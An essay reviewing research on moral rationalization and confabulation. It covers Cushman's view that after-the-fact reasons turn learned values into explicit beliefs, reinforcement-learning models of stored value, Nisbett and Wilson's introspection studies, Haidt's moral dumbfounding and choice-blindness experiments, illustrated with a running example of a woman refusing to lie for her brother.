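# Rationalization as a way of turning implicitly learned values into explicit moral beliefs

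## Verdicts, reasons and two ways of storing value

People often judge an act right or wrong before they have a reason, and find one only when someone asks. Psychologists call finding reasons after the fact *rationalization*. The word is usually a criticism. Ernest Jones introduced it to psychoanalysis in 1908 to describe inventing a reason for an act without recognizing one's real motive, and it still carries some suggestion of self-deception.

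Anna's brother skipped a family lunch to watch football, and he asks her to tell their mother that he was ill. Anna immediately feels that she shouldn't. She looks for a reason only when he asks why not, and she says that their mother would find out and stop trusting both of them. If her refusal actually came from an aversion to lying that she picked up as a child, and the thought of their mother's trust played no part in it, then her reason is false as an account of why she refused. But their mother might well find out, trust does matter, and Anna may remember both points the next time someone asks her to cover for them. This raises the question of whether a reason found after a moral verdict can be worth anything, and for what purpose. The question applies to anyone who explains a moral verdict, and more recently to AI systems, which explain theirs fluently.

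### What a stated reason can do

The psychologist Fiery Cushman uses the word without implying criticism. In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), he defines rationalization as constructing beliefs and desires that would have made an action or verdict rational, usually after it has occurred, and often then adopting them. This reverses the order of rational action, which starts from beliefs and desires and works out what to do. Anna reaches her verdict first, then constructs the belief that her mother would find out and the desire to keep her mother's trust, which together would have made refusing the sensible choice.

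Philosophers often use "rationalization" in a narrower and more critical sense. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) define it as what happens when a factor with little bearing on whether a conclusion is justified, such as self-interest, makes a person favour that conclusion and then biases the search for justifications. A large part of the dispute is whether a childhood aversion to lying is such a factor. Cushman's neutral sense is the better one to start from because it doesn't settle that question by definition.

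The last step in his definition, called *adoption* here, is coming to hold the constructed belief or desire and acting on it. A person can construct a belief or desire without adopting it. For example, Anna could give her brother the reason about their mother and forget it by the evening.

*Confabulation* is sincerely giving a reason for one's behaviour that did not produce it. Sincerity distinguishes it from lying. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Lisa Bortolotti (2017) prefers to define it by the explanation's poor grounding rather than its falsehood, because a person with no access to the causes of a choice might still give the right explanation by luck, though she grants that such explanations are usually false. If Anna tells her brother that the thought of their mother stopped her, she confabulates. If she tells him that she doesn't know what stopped her but offers a good reason anyway, she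 rationalizes without confabulating.

Two of Bortolotti's invented shoppers show why the difference matters. Both choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings because of its position, as many people did in a well-known experiment. Asked to explain his choice, Roberto says his pair was the brightest. He is wrong about the cause, and in giving the answer he also comes to believe, falsely, that the pair is the brightest. Swati takes the same question as a request for a justification. She mentions brightness because it is a good reason to choose stockings, without claiming that it influenced her. Her answer also fails because the four pairs are equally bright, which we can show without learning anything about her psychology.

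The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out a standard distinction in the philosophy of action among reasons that favour an action, reasons for which someone acts, and reasons that merely explain the action. One consideration can play several of these roles. For example, the fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity may both favour the tax and be the finance minister's reason for introducing it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because her husband sells low-sugar drinks, a reason that explains the tax without favouring it. The entry also notes that considerations which favour an action are ones to attend to in deliberation, which concerns choices not yet made.

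A stated reason can therefore report what caused a verdict, justify the verdict, or guide later conduct, and it can fail at one of these while succeeding at another. Anna's reason fails as a report, by stipulation. Whether it justifies her refusal depends on how likely her mother is to find out and how much the loss of trust would matter, and learning that the reason came after the verdict changes neither. It guides her later conduct only if she adopts it. Her old aversion applied to lies whether or not they would be discovered, but someone who avoids lying only because lies are discovered has no objection to a lie that never will be. So adopting a reason can change what a person does as well as what she says about it, and not always for the better.

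### A value with no record of its origin

How could someone reach a verdict and have no idea what produced it? One answer comes from research on reinforcement learning, the study of how animals, people and machines learn from reward and punishment. A *model-free value* is a stored estimate of how good an action is, learned from past reward and punishment, with no record of why. The name reflects what the learner lacks, a model of which actions lead to which results. After each outcome the learner revises the estimate by a simple rule:

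Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the current estimate for the action, r is the reward that followed (negative if it was a punishment), and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The *prediction error*, r − Q, is the gap between the actual reward and the one the learner expected. In Cushman's example in *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), an estimate of 1.3 rises to 1.5 after a reward of 2.0, which corresponds to a learning rate of a little under 0.3.

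Suppose Anna is five years old and tells three lies. She receives a punishment worth −10 for each. Her estimate for lying starts at 0, and α is 0.5.

| Lie | Q before | Prediction error (r − Q) | Change in Q | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | −5 | −5 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −7.5 | −2.5 | −1.25 | −8.75 |

Each punishment moves Anna's estimate half the remaining distance to −10, so each one surprises her less than the last. The final estimate includes half the size of the latest punishment, a quarter of the one before and an eighth of the first, even if Anna remembers none of them.

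The figure is enough to steer Anna away from lying, but it doesn't record why lying went badly. A single punishment of −17.5 would have left her with the same −8.75. So would three occasions when nobody punished her but a friend burst into tears, provided that each felt equally bad. Nobody, including Anna, could work out from the figure alone whether lying went badly because it hurt people, because it angered her parents, or because she was clumsy at it and got caught.

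Two refinements make such values more capable, though no more informative. First, the learner stores a value for an action in a particular situation, so swinging a hammer at a nail can have a good value and swinging one at a shin a bad value. Second, the learner can pass values backwards along a chain of actions by treating the value of the next action as if it were a reward, a method called temporal difference learning. Suppose Anna makes up an excuse and then uses it. Nobody punishes her for making it up, but using it already has a value of −8.75, so with α at 0.5 the update gives making it up a value of −4.375. An action can therefore come to feel bad even when it is several steps removed from anything bad that ever happened. Cushman writes that for a learner of this kind, trained to find its way through a maze, a certain move feels good but the learner "has no idea why".

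### Planning from beliefs and desires

*Planning*, or model-based control, means choosing an action by predicting its outcomes from beliefs and weighing them by desires. In symbols, the expected value of an action a is the sum, over its possible outcomes o, of how likely the outcome is times how much the person wants it:

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

The probabilities are beliefs and the values V(o) are desires. Suppose the adult Anna believes there is a 30 per cent chance that her mother will find out, and values the loss of trust at −20 and sparing her brother a quarrel at +4. Telling the lie then has an expected value of 4 + 0.3 × (−20) = −2, so she refuses if refusing is worth 0.

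The two methods agree so far, but they give different answers when circumstances change. Anna learns that her mother is moving abroad and will rarely hear family gossip, so the chance of discovery drops to 5 per cent. This one piece of news is enough to change the sum to 4 − 1 = 3, which favours lying, but the stored value remains at −8.75. Gershman and colleagues point out in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) that a model-free system cannot adjust to a change in the world until it has directly experienced the consequences.

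Experiments on rats show the same contrast. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it elsewhere until it loses interest in food before returning it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing. A stored value for lever-pressing explains this, since that value isn't connected to the food the rat no longer wants. Under other conditions the rat stops, which suggests that it can also predict what the lever brings. Cushman concludes that rats, like people, have both kinds of mechanism. His 2020 article gives the human example of a person who enters a sleeping baby's room and turns on the light out of habit.

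Planning is much more adaptable than relying on stored values, but it takes far more computation. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4¹⁰ possible ten-step plans, a little over a million, and a planner that checked them all would have to predict the results of each. A learner with stored values only has to compare four numbers at each step. Similarly, most people retrieve 25 + 25 from memory but have to work out 26 + 52. Planning works well for choosing between mortgages, which differ in a few figures, but badly for choosing between houses, which differ in more ways than anyone could list.

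If Anna refused by planning, her refusal had a reason in the full sense, the 30 per cent and the −20, and she could in principle report it when her brother asks why, though nothing guarantees that people identify such reasons correctly. If she refused because of the stored −8.75, no belief about her mother produced the refusal, and the most she could honestly report is that lying feels wrong. The 2013 paper gives a similar example, in which someone might tell George the truth because lying is wrong or because deceiving him would end up harming him. If Anna has only the feeling that lying is wrong, she has to construct a reason of the second kind.

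### How far moral reactions fit the picture

Cushman argues that people acquire part of their aversion to acts such as pushing and hitting in this way, because punishment and the victim's distress usually follow such acts in childhood, and watching others or hearing warnings can train the same values. He cites a study in which volunteers performed pretend harms, such as firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Although none of them expected an injury, their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched the same acts or made similar harmless movements.

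The evidence supports, at most, the claim that model-free reinforcement learning explains part of deontological moral judgment. Ayars (2016), in *Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Explain Deontological Moral Judgments?*, objects that people learn to find many actions aversive without judging them morally wrong, so a moral judgment must require more than learned aversion. She also finds little evidence for a central prediction of the account, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will, other things equal, make different moral judgments.

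The update rule is also in doubt. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 people who learned simple choices from reward. A fast process based on working memory and a slower one resembling habit explained their behaviour best, and neither worked like a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. By contrast, *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) reports evidence from a different task that people do use model-free learning, alongside planning over whole sequences of actions. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024) argues against treating model-free learning as a model of habit at all, because such learning always depends on how rewarding the outcomes are, whereas a true habit continues regardless of them.

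These disputes don't resolve the puzzle about Anna, because neither a habit nor a stored value records its reasons. They matter more for anyone who hopes to learn something from her aversion to lying. A value built from rewards and punishments carries some information about how lying turned out, while a tendency built from mere repetition would reflect only what she used to do, so there would be much less to learn from it.

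There are three main views of what Anna's reason is worth. On the confabulation reading, she made up her remark about their mother after the fact, and it reveals little about her verdict. Cushman holds that constructing the reason is useful because it draws out information stored in instincts, habits and norms and turns it into beliefs and desires that she can plan with. Other accounts explain the reason in terms of her reputation or her self-image. In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that people rationalize chiefly to manage their reputations, and that if Anna later lives by the reason she gave, she does so because her brother will hold her to it.

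## The confabulation reading: reasons as stories told afterwards

Defenders of the confabulation reading think that Anna is sincere but wrong about why she refused to lie for her brother. They think she would have given much the same explanation whatever had stopped her, and that most people are sincerely wrong about their own reasons far more often than they notice.

### Answers that an onlooker could have given

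The classic case for this view is about introspection in general and has little to do with morality. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) defend three claims. First, people often cannot say accurately what influenced their judgments and choices. Second, when they try, they may not consult any memory of how they decided, and may rely instead on theories, many of them from their culture, about what causes such responses. Third, when they get the answer right, it is because the theory happened to fit the case, not because they observed the cause directly.

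Suppose we ask a man why he enjoyed a party, and he says he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties and came up with a plausible answer. He would then have used information that an outsider lacks only to check that the people he dislikes most hadn't been there.

Their best-known experiment, which resembles Bortolotti's example of the two shoppers, was set up as a consumer survey. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality, and then asked why. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position. When interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence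 people's choices with the smell of the garments.

It is less clear that the shoppers had no access to the cause. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, argues that failing to report a cause does not show that it is inaccessible. The experimenters could see an effect of position because they compared dozens of choices, but a shopper had no idea that anyone would sort her answer by position. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that people may have been habitually passing over the first things they saw in favour of later ones. A shopper who did that might know that she had looked along the row and settled on the last pair because nothing earlier was better, without thinking of this as an effect of position. Stafford adds that giving and defending an implausible answer may be a rational response to an impossible question, such as which of several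 identical pairs someone prefers.

His objection better explains why the shoppers didn't mention position than why they denied its influence. But Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish, so even the denials are weaker evidence than they seem.

In another of their experiments, which doesn't depend on an impossible question, 81 students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean" with "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled how often students gave the related answer (here the brand Tide), from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never cited them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. For many of them this may have been true. If 10 per cent would have given the answer without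 the cue, about half of those who gave it with the cue would have done so anyway. Nisbett and Wilson accept the general point that people may often have been right to say that something else mattered more.

Their strongest evidence comes from comparing people's reports with the guesses of outsiders. In a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, women read a long file on someone applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how each fact had affected each judgment. Other women, who saw no file, said how such facts would affect their judgment of someone. In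 the table, 1 means that two sets of answers rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means that they were unrelated.

| Judgment | Readers' reports compared with the real effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had affected their judgment of intelligence and wrong about the other three judgments. The outsiders gave nearly the same answers as the readers in all four cases, and their guesses about intelligence were just as accurate. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than a report from an observer who has only a general description of the situation. Anna's reason would probably fail this test, because a stranger who was told that a woman had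 refused to lie to her mother on her brother's behalf might well suggest that the mother would have found out.

Each correlation in the study covers only five facts and uses averages over all the readers, so it can't show whether a particular reader knew what had moved her. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that readers did have some access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments are a poor guide to how often people are wrong in daily life. They accept that people will often be right. For example, a man can say accurately why he dislikes a stranger who has just hit him, because the cause is obvious and plausible.

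Philosophers still disagree about what the stockings study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. On this view, a shopper might be right about what went through her mind as she compared the stockings and still not know why she favoured the pair on the right. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't support the reason Anna gave if her brother wanted to know what stopped her, because that is a question about a cause.

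### Explaining without the facts

Some patients who have had brain surgery explain their actions when we can be sure they lack access to the cause. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the fibres that connect the two hemispheres of the brain. Afterwards, a picture that appears briefly on the patient's left reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that controlled his speech had no information about the snow, and his answer linked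 the shovel to the chicken instead.

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) presents split-brain patients as the most dramatic example of explanation after the fact. It reports Gazzaniga's conclusion that consciousness cannot access the parts of the mind that produce most behaviour, and that an "interpreter" constantly generates hypotheses about why the self has just acted.

Stafford replies that these patients are exceptional and show only that people can confabulate, not that ordinary people do it all the time. This seems right. Anna's brain is intact, but if a stored value stopped her, she is in a similar position, because introspection can't recover a reason that was never stored with the value. The patients are good evidence of what people say when they have to explain an action without the relevant facts, but they don't show how many moral verdicts come about that way.

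### The intuition and its lawyer

Haidt extended the argument to morality. His *social intuitionist model* holds that moral judgment usually comes from moral intuition. A verdict appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval but no awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning, which is conscious and takes effort, usually comes afterwards, when someone asks for a justification. The person then builds a case for her verdict as a lawyer would, though it seems to her that she reached it by looking at the facts.

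In Haidt's model, Anna's intuition produces her judgment, and she then searches for arguments to support it. If she persuades her brother with them, they work by triggering a new intuition in him, perhaps by making him picture their mother's face. Her disapproval alone may also influence him, because people tend to adopt the judgments of those close to them. Haidt allows that private reasoning can change a judgment too. People can override a weak intuition by logic, or trigger a competing one by imagining themselves in someone else's place. He expects both to be uncommon outside groups such as philosophers.

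He gives four reasons to doubt that reasoning usually causes moral judgment. First, people make other kinds of judgment quickly and automatically, and there is no obvious reason why morality should be different. Second, when people do reason, they often aim for a conclusion that keeps them in agreement with their friends or protects their worldview. Third, they readily construct justifications after the fact, as Nisbett and Wilson found. Fourth, moral behaviour correlates more with moral emotion than with skill in moral reasoning. Psychopaths are the extreme case, since they can understand that an act harms someone and not care.

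Haidt gives the example of young children, who often explain that an act is wrong because the person who does it will get punished. If they based their verdicts on this, they should think that an act nobody punishes is fine. Yet other studies found that young children call hitting and pulling hair wrong whether or not anyone punishes them, and even if adults order them. Haidt concludes that a child who mentions punishment is giving a reason that sounds plausible, perhaps one that she has heard from adults. These studies are better evidence than a mere match between reasons and verdicts. People who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, for example, but that would be true whichever produced the other. To find out whether a reason supports a verdict, we need to remove the reason and see whether the verdict changes.

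### Taking the reasons away

Haidt tries to do this with his most famous evidence, people's responses to a story he wrote about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college who decide to have sex once while travelling together. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that it was wrong. They mention inbreeding and then remember the contraception, or they say that the two will be hurt although the story says otherwise. Many end up saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt calls this *moral dumbfounding*, which means holding on to a moral judgment stubbornly, and with some puzzlement, without supporting reasons.

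In the original study, reported in *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a departmental report from Lund University, an interviewer played devil's advocate with only 31 American undergraduates. At first 20 per cent of them said that what Julie and Mark did was acceptable, and by the end 32 per cent did. According to *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, 2019), people's first justifications tended to appeal to harms that incest causes in general, and most people still condemned the act after the interviewer had rejected those justifications.

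Dumbfounding supports the confabulation reading indirectly, through the reasons people give before they admit to having none. If they abandon the point about inbreeding but keep their verdict, the verdict probably never depended on it. The admission itself isn't confabulation, and may be entirely accurate.

That inference works only if people really give up their reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that they don't. They first asked 24 students to rate the story's believability from 0 to 100. The students readily believed that the pair would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that the pair and those close to them would suffer no bad consequences (20). When an interviewer tells such people that no harm occurred, they still have their reason, but it becomes awkward to mention.

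Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the act. None of those who heard the interviewer's counterargument changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 chose a statement saying they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so by the usual standard they were dumbfounded. Yet none of the 21 believed that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of them said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur. Some had dropped reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address, such as the risk of harm, which is a reason to object to drunk driving even when nobody gets hurt.

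In a third study, with 53 students, the researchers looked for people who had no reason, by their own standards, to condemn the act. To qualify, a student had to believe both that Julie and Mark came to no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen qualified, and four of them condemned the act. After follow-up interviews, only one of the 53 students still condemned it in the stubborn and puzzled way that the definition requires.

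In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied that endorsing a reason is not enough to show that a judgment rests on it, because people readily agree to reasons that fit what they already think. Stronger evidence would be mentioning the reason without prompting and applying it consistently to other cases. In one study they set aside only the people who both mentioned a reason and endorsed it, and in another they also tested whether people applied reasons about harm consistently. They found dumbfounding in both, and few people passed all the tests for a reason based on harm. They also object that Royzman and colleagues, who blame social pressure for dumbfounding, applied social pressure themselves in their follow-up interviews. Royzman and colleagues reduced the number of cases from four to one by pointing out people's inconsistencies and inviting them to revise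 their answers.

In Royzman's third study, 29 per cent of the 14 students who had no reason by their own standards condemned the act, compared with 82 per cent of the other 39. Verdicts and beliefs about harm clearly go together, which is a problem for any theory on which they are unrelated. But the students gave their verdicts weeks before the researchers asked about their beliefs, and some may have come to expect harm because they already thought the act was wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that this can happen. Their results show that people who seem dumbfounded usually have reasons, but not that the reasons came first. Even if dumbfounding were very rare, confabulation could still be common, because someone who confabulates always has a reason to offer.

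### Defending an answer one never gave

The clearest examples of false reasons come from experiments in which researchers secretly swap what a person chose for something else. In the first of these, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that participants failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and that some cited features that only the rejected face had. Those features could not have been what attracted them to the face they chose. Psychologists call the failure to notice *choice blindness*. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues,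 2014) reports that researchers have replicated it in a variety of domains.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried it with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the others rated current controversies, such as whether governments ought to be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When people folded the first page of the two-page questionnaire over the back of the clipboard, a lightly glued slip of paper came off and stuck to the board. Underneath were the same statements with some of them reversed, so that "forbidden" had become "permitted", but the ratings were unchanged. The experimenter then asked people to turn back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explain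 them, including two for which the statement had been reversed.

People corrected 47 per cent of the reversed answers, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Of all the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal. All three raters, who read the transcripts without knowing which answers had been reversed, judged that 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Some of the missed reversals concerned matters on which people had real opinions. The average unnoticed reversal moved a person's answer by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People were more likely to notice a reversal when they had stronger opinions about the statement, but they still missed nearly a third of the reversals when they had originally answered with a 1 or a 9. People who said that they held strong moral opinions in general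 were no better at noticing than anyone else.

A listener would have had trouble telling which explanations were false. The raters also estimated each speaker's position from the transcript alone, and their estimates matched the speaker's apparent rating at least as closely for the reversed answers (a correlation of 0.71) as for the unaltered ones (0.59). It is reasonable to suspect that people construct their ordinary explanations in the same way, but the experiment can't confirm this, because nobody knows what produced the original ratings. Some participants may also have simply made the best case for the position in front of them, as Swati did in Bortolotti's example. Whether they went on to hold the new opinion is a separate question.

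The results are awkward for Haidt as well. Hall and colleagues point out that if moral judgment came from gut feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong and more people should have noticed them. They suggest that argument plays a larger part in moral judgment than sentiment-based theories allow. Haidt could answer that opinions about email surveillance rest on fairly weak intuitions, and that few people would fail to notice if a form said they approved of Julie and Mark. Nothing on the questionnaire was quite so visceral. But this answer limits his model to cases that provoke strong feelings, and many moral opinions are more like those about surveillance.

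### When stated reasons track the verdict

Most of these experiments looked for people giving wrong reasons, so it is not surprising that they found some. Audun Dahl and his colleagues tested whether a reason people gave made a difference to their judgments. In a commentary on Cushman's article, Dahl and Talia Waltzer describe interviews in which adolescents and adults considered pushing one person to his death to save five others. In the first study, 81 per cent said it would be wrong, and nearly half of these explained that the victim was not involved in the situation. If that was what mattered to them, involving the victim should change their judgment. In the second study, the person to be pushed had tried to kill the five, and only 27 per cent said pushing him would be wrong.

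At least for the group as a whole, the stated reason here passes the kind of test that the children's remarks about punishment failed. The two percentages don't show whether the people who mentioned the victim's innocence were the ones whose verdicts depended on it, but it would be an odd coincidence if they weren't.

Defenders of the confabulation reading can accept all of this. Nisbett and Wilson would say that everyone in our culture knows that innocence matters, so people could name the right cause without having observed it in themselves, just as the readers of the job file did for intelligence. Haidt could say that the intuition itself responds to innocence, and that people noticed this later or guessed it. Both replies are fair, but anyone who makes them must accept that a person can construct a reason after the verdict, from common knowledge, and still give a *faithful explanation*,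 one that names the factors that produced the verdict. So we can't conclude that a reason is false just because it came afterwards.

Dahl and Waltzer draw a bolder conclusion, that reasoning is pervasive and rationalization is rare. They argue that non-rational influences mostly affect choices between nearly equal options. Passing disgust, for example, might raise the severity of a moral rating from 3 to 14 on a 100-point scale, but it rarely if ever turns "okay" into "wrong". The study with identical stockings fits this argument well, while the survey in the park fits it less well, since people defended positions far from their own. However, the clipboard trick changed what people had to explain without affecting how they had reached their first opinion. Sensible considerations may therefore guide most moral verdicts, even if people are poor at telling which considerations guided theirs.

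Part of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Dahl and Waltzer define it as forming beliefs or decisions in accordance with considerations that people articulate and endorse. If someone's intuition responds to the victim's innocence and they later mention that innocence, the episode seems to meet this definition, but Haidt would call it an intuition with a justification added afterwards.

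### What a false report leaves open

The experiments leave little doubt that people can explain themselves sincerely and fluently and still be wrong, but they don't establish how often this happens. To find out, researchers would need a fair sample of everyday moral verdicts and an independent way of knowing what produced each one, and nobody has had both. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about where explanations come from, the error rate should vary a great deal with the subject. People should be wrong most often when the real cause is something nobody regards as a reason, such as an item's position on a table, and least often when the cause is something everybody regards as a reason, such as an attempt to kill five people. Anna's case lies somewhere in between. She could have given "Lying is wrong" as her reason, which would have been close to the truth but would not have impressed her brother.

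A false reason may still be useful. Nisbett and Wilson warn social scientists who want to know the causes of behaviour that people's reports about what influenced them may have little value, except to those who study explanations for their own sake. The warning is sound for that purpose, but they also say that the common theories people draw on need not be wrong in general, only wrongly applied to the case at hand. The belief that lies tend to come out and cost people trust could be worth having even if it is a poor account of why Anna refused.

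## Cushman's proposal: actions as evidence about what to believe and want

Cushman accepts much of the confabulation reading but disagrees about what the made-up story is good for. When Anna's brother asks why she won't lie for him, he wants to know what stopped her. Cushman thinks that in cases like hers, people instead answer the question of what facts would have made the action worth doing. "Mother would find out and stop trusting us" may be a good answer to that question even if it poorly explains what stopped Anna.

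Cushman compares people to Jason Bourne, the film character who has lost his memory but finds that he can strip a gun and speak a dozen languages. Bourne uses the things he does without thinking to work out who he is and what to fear. Cushman claims that everyone is in a milder version of this position, because evolution, other people and past experience have trained us to do many things without leaving us a record of why.

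### From an action to a belief

Changing one's beliefs to fit one's behaviour seems to make mistakes worse. Suppose a man wants a cookie, believes that the cookies are in the kitchen, and absent-mindedly walks into the living room. If he rationalizes, he will decide that he didn't want a cookie after all, or that the cookies are in the living room. He then loses a good desire or a true belief because of a harmless slip. Cushman grants that if behaviour came only from sound reasoning or from error, rationalization would only do harm. Sound reasoning would leave no mismatch to explain, so people would learn only from their mistakes and draw the wrong lesson from them.

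His argument therefore depends on behaviour having other sources. It runs as follows:

1. Instincts, norms and habits influence what people do without going through beliefs and desires.
2. Natural selection, cultural evolution and reinforcement shaped these influences, so on average they favour actions that pay.
3. What a person does is therefore evidence about what the world is like and what is worth wanting.
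4. She can extract this evidence by working out which beliefs and desires would have made her action rational.
5. If she adopts them, she will plan better in future.

Cushman uses "norm" narrowly, to mean a direct pull, learned from others, towards an action. Someone who keeps kosher because it just feels right is following a norm. Someone who keeps kosher because she believes that God asks it of her, or because she wants to get along with her religious friends, is reasoning from a belief or a desire, even though she learned that belief or desire from others too.

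Cushman's argument depends mostly on the claim that these influences favour beneficial actions. The quality of stockings never shaped shoppers' preference for the rightmost pair, so Bortolotti's Roberto had nothing true to learn from his choice. Cushman makes a similar point about laboratory studies. Experimenters usually trick people into an arbitrary or unwise act so that they can control its cause. Anyone who draws a lesson from such an act is bound to draw a bad one. This is a fair reply to critics who cite those studies as proof that rationalization is harmful, but it also means that the studies can't show that rationalization does any good.

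Cushman's simplest example is a woman who recoils from a snake without knowing that snakes can be venomous. Her recoil is an instinct, an innate link between what she sees and what she does, rather than the result of a belief. If she then tries to explain it in terms of beliefs and desires, she may conclude that snakes are dangerous, or come to want to avoid them. Many snakes are dangerous, and wanting to avoid them is sensible.

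She would have recoiled from the next snake anyway, but Cushman argues that believing snakes are dangerous is useful because it lets her plan, and planning is more flexible than instinct. The instinct only works when there is a snake in front of her. With the belief, she can wear boots in long grass, ask a guide which paths to avoid, and warn a friend who is about to put a hand under a rock. These changes matter because natural selection favours a true belief only if it improves behaviour. The instinct remains useful because it is faster.

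She also has to infer the right belief. Recoiling would have been just as sensible if snakes breathed fire or shot crossbows, or if all long, thin things were dangerous. She can rule out these explanations only because she already knows that animals don't use crossbows and that most long, thin things are safe. Cushman treats this step as a form of *inverse planning*, which means inferring the beliefs and desires that best explain an observed action, usually by Bayes' rule. Much of her conclusion therefore comes from what she already knew, and a person who knew less, or had odd beliefs about animals, would learn less from the same recoil.

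Sometimes she should learn nothing. If the snake turns out to be made of rubber, Cushman expects her to treat the recoil as a misfire rather than conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous, though he admits that he can't yet say exactly how people make this judgment. In a commentary on his article, Rebecca Saxe and Daniel Nettle point out that people can always explain an action by saying "it just feels bad" or "I always do that". They ask him to predict when people will stop at such an explanation, as Anna could have, and when they will construct a reason.

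### A false history and a true belief

Cushman calls rationalization rational in two senses. In the first, it is adaptive, meaning that it benefits the people who do it on average and over time, although it often goes wrong. Nobody has measured whether the gains outweigh the losses. Cushman gives reasons to expect that they do, but as Jason D'Cruz notes in another commentary, this remains an empirical conjecture.

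In the second sense, rationalization is rational because it resembles the valid inference an ideal reasoner would use to work out someone's beliefs and desires from her behaviour. People might reach roughly the same conclusions by a much cruder process, such as disliking inconsistency and removing it in the easiest way, and Cushman doesn't claim that they calculate probabilities. Being rational in one sense doesn't guarantee being rational in the other, since someone could reason impeccably from an instinct that no longer suits her surroundings and end up worse off.

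He sets out the inference with two simple formulas. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and natural selection produces an instinctive one from facts about the world:

f(fitness, environment) = policy

Humans recoil from snakes because some snakes really were venomous and their bites really did reduce people's chances of surviving and having children. Rationalization works backwards from the policy:

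f⁻¹(policy) = desires, beliefs

Strictly speaking, the second function is not the inverse of the first, because the first takes facts as input and the second returns mental states. Cushman makes this substitution deliberately. No belief or desire produced the instinct, so an explanation that mentions them is false. But beliefs are supposed to match the environment, and he thinks desires are supposed to represent, roughly, what is good for the organism's fitness. So if a belief and a desire would have produced the same behaviour, there is a good chance that the belief is true and the desire is helpful. The notation also hides the problem that many combinations of belief and desire would produce the same policy, which is why the woman needed her background knowledge.

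The result is a *useful fiction*, an explanation that is false about what caused an action but yields true beliefs or helpful desires. For example, someone might falsely explain, "I jumped back because I believed the snake was dangerous," and still arrive at the true belief that snakes are dangerous. Cushman thinks that people construct new beliefs and desires in this way, rather than discovering reasons that were already at work unconsciously.

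Cushman's argument is weaker for desires than for beliefs. A belief that matches the facts is true whatever produced it, but a desire that promotes survival and reproduction is good only by that standard. Cushman acknowledges that "improvement" here means greater biological fitness, and that philosophers may want a different kind. This is a problem for applying his argument to moral verdicts, because a person could improve her fitness by wanting something cruel.

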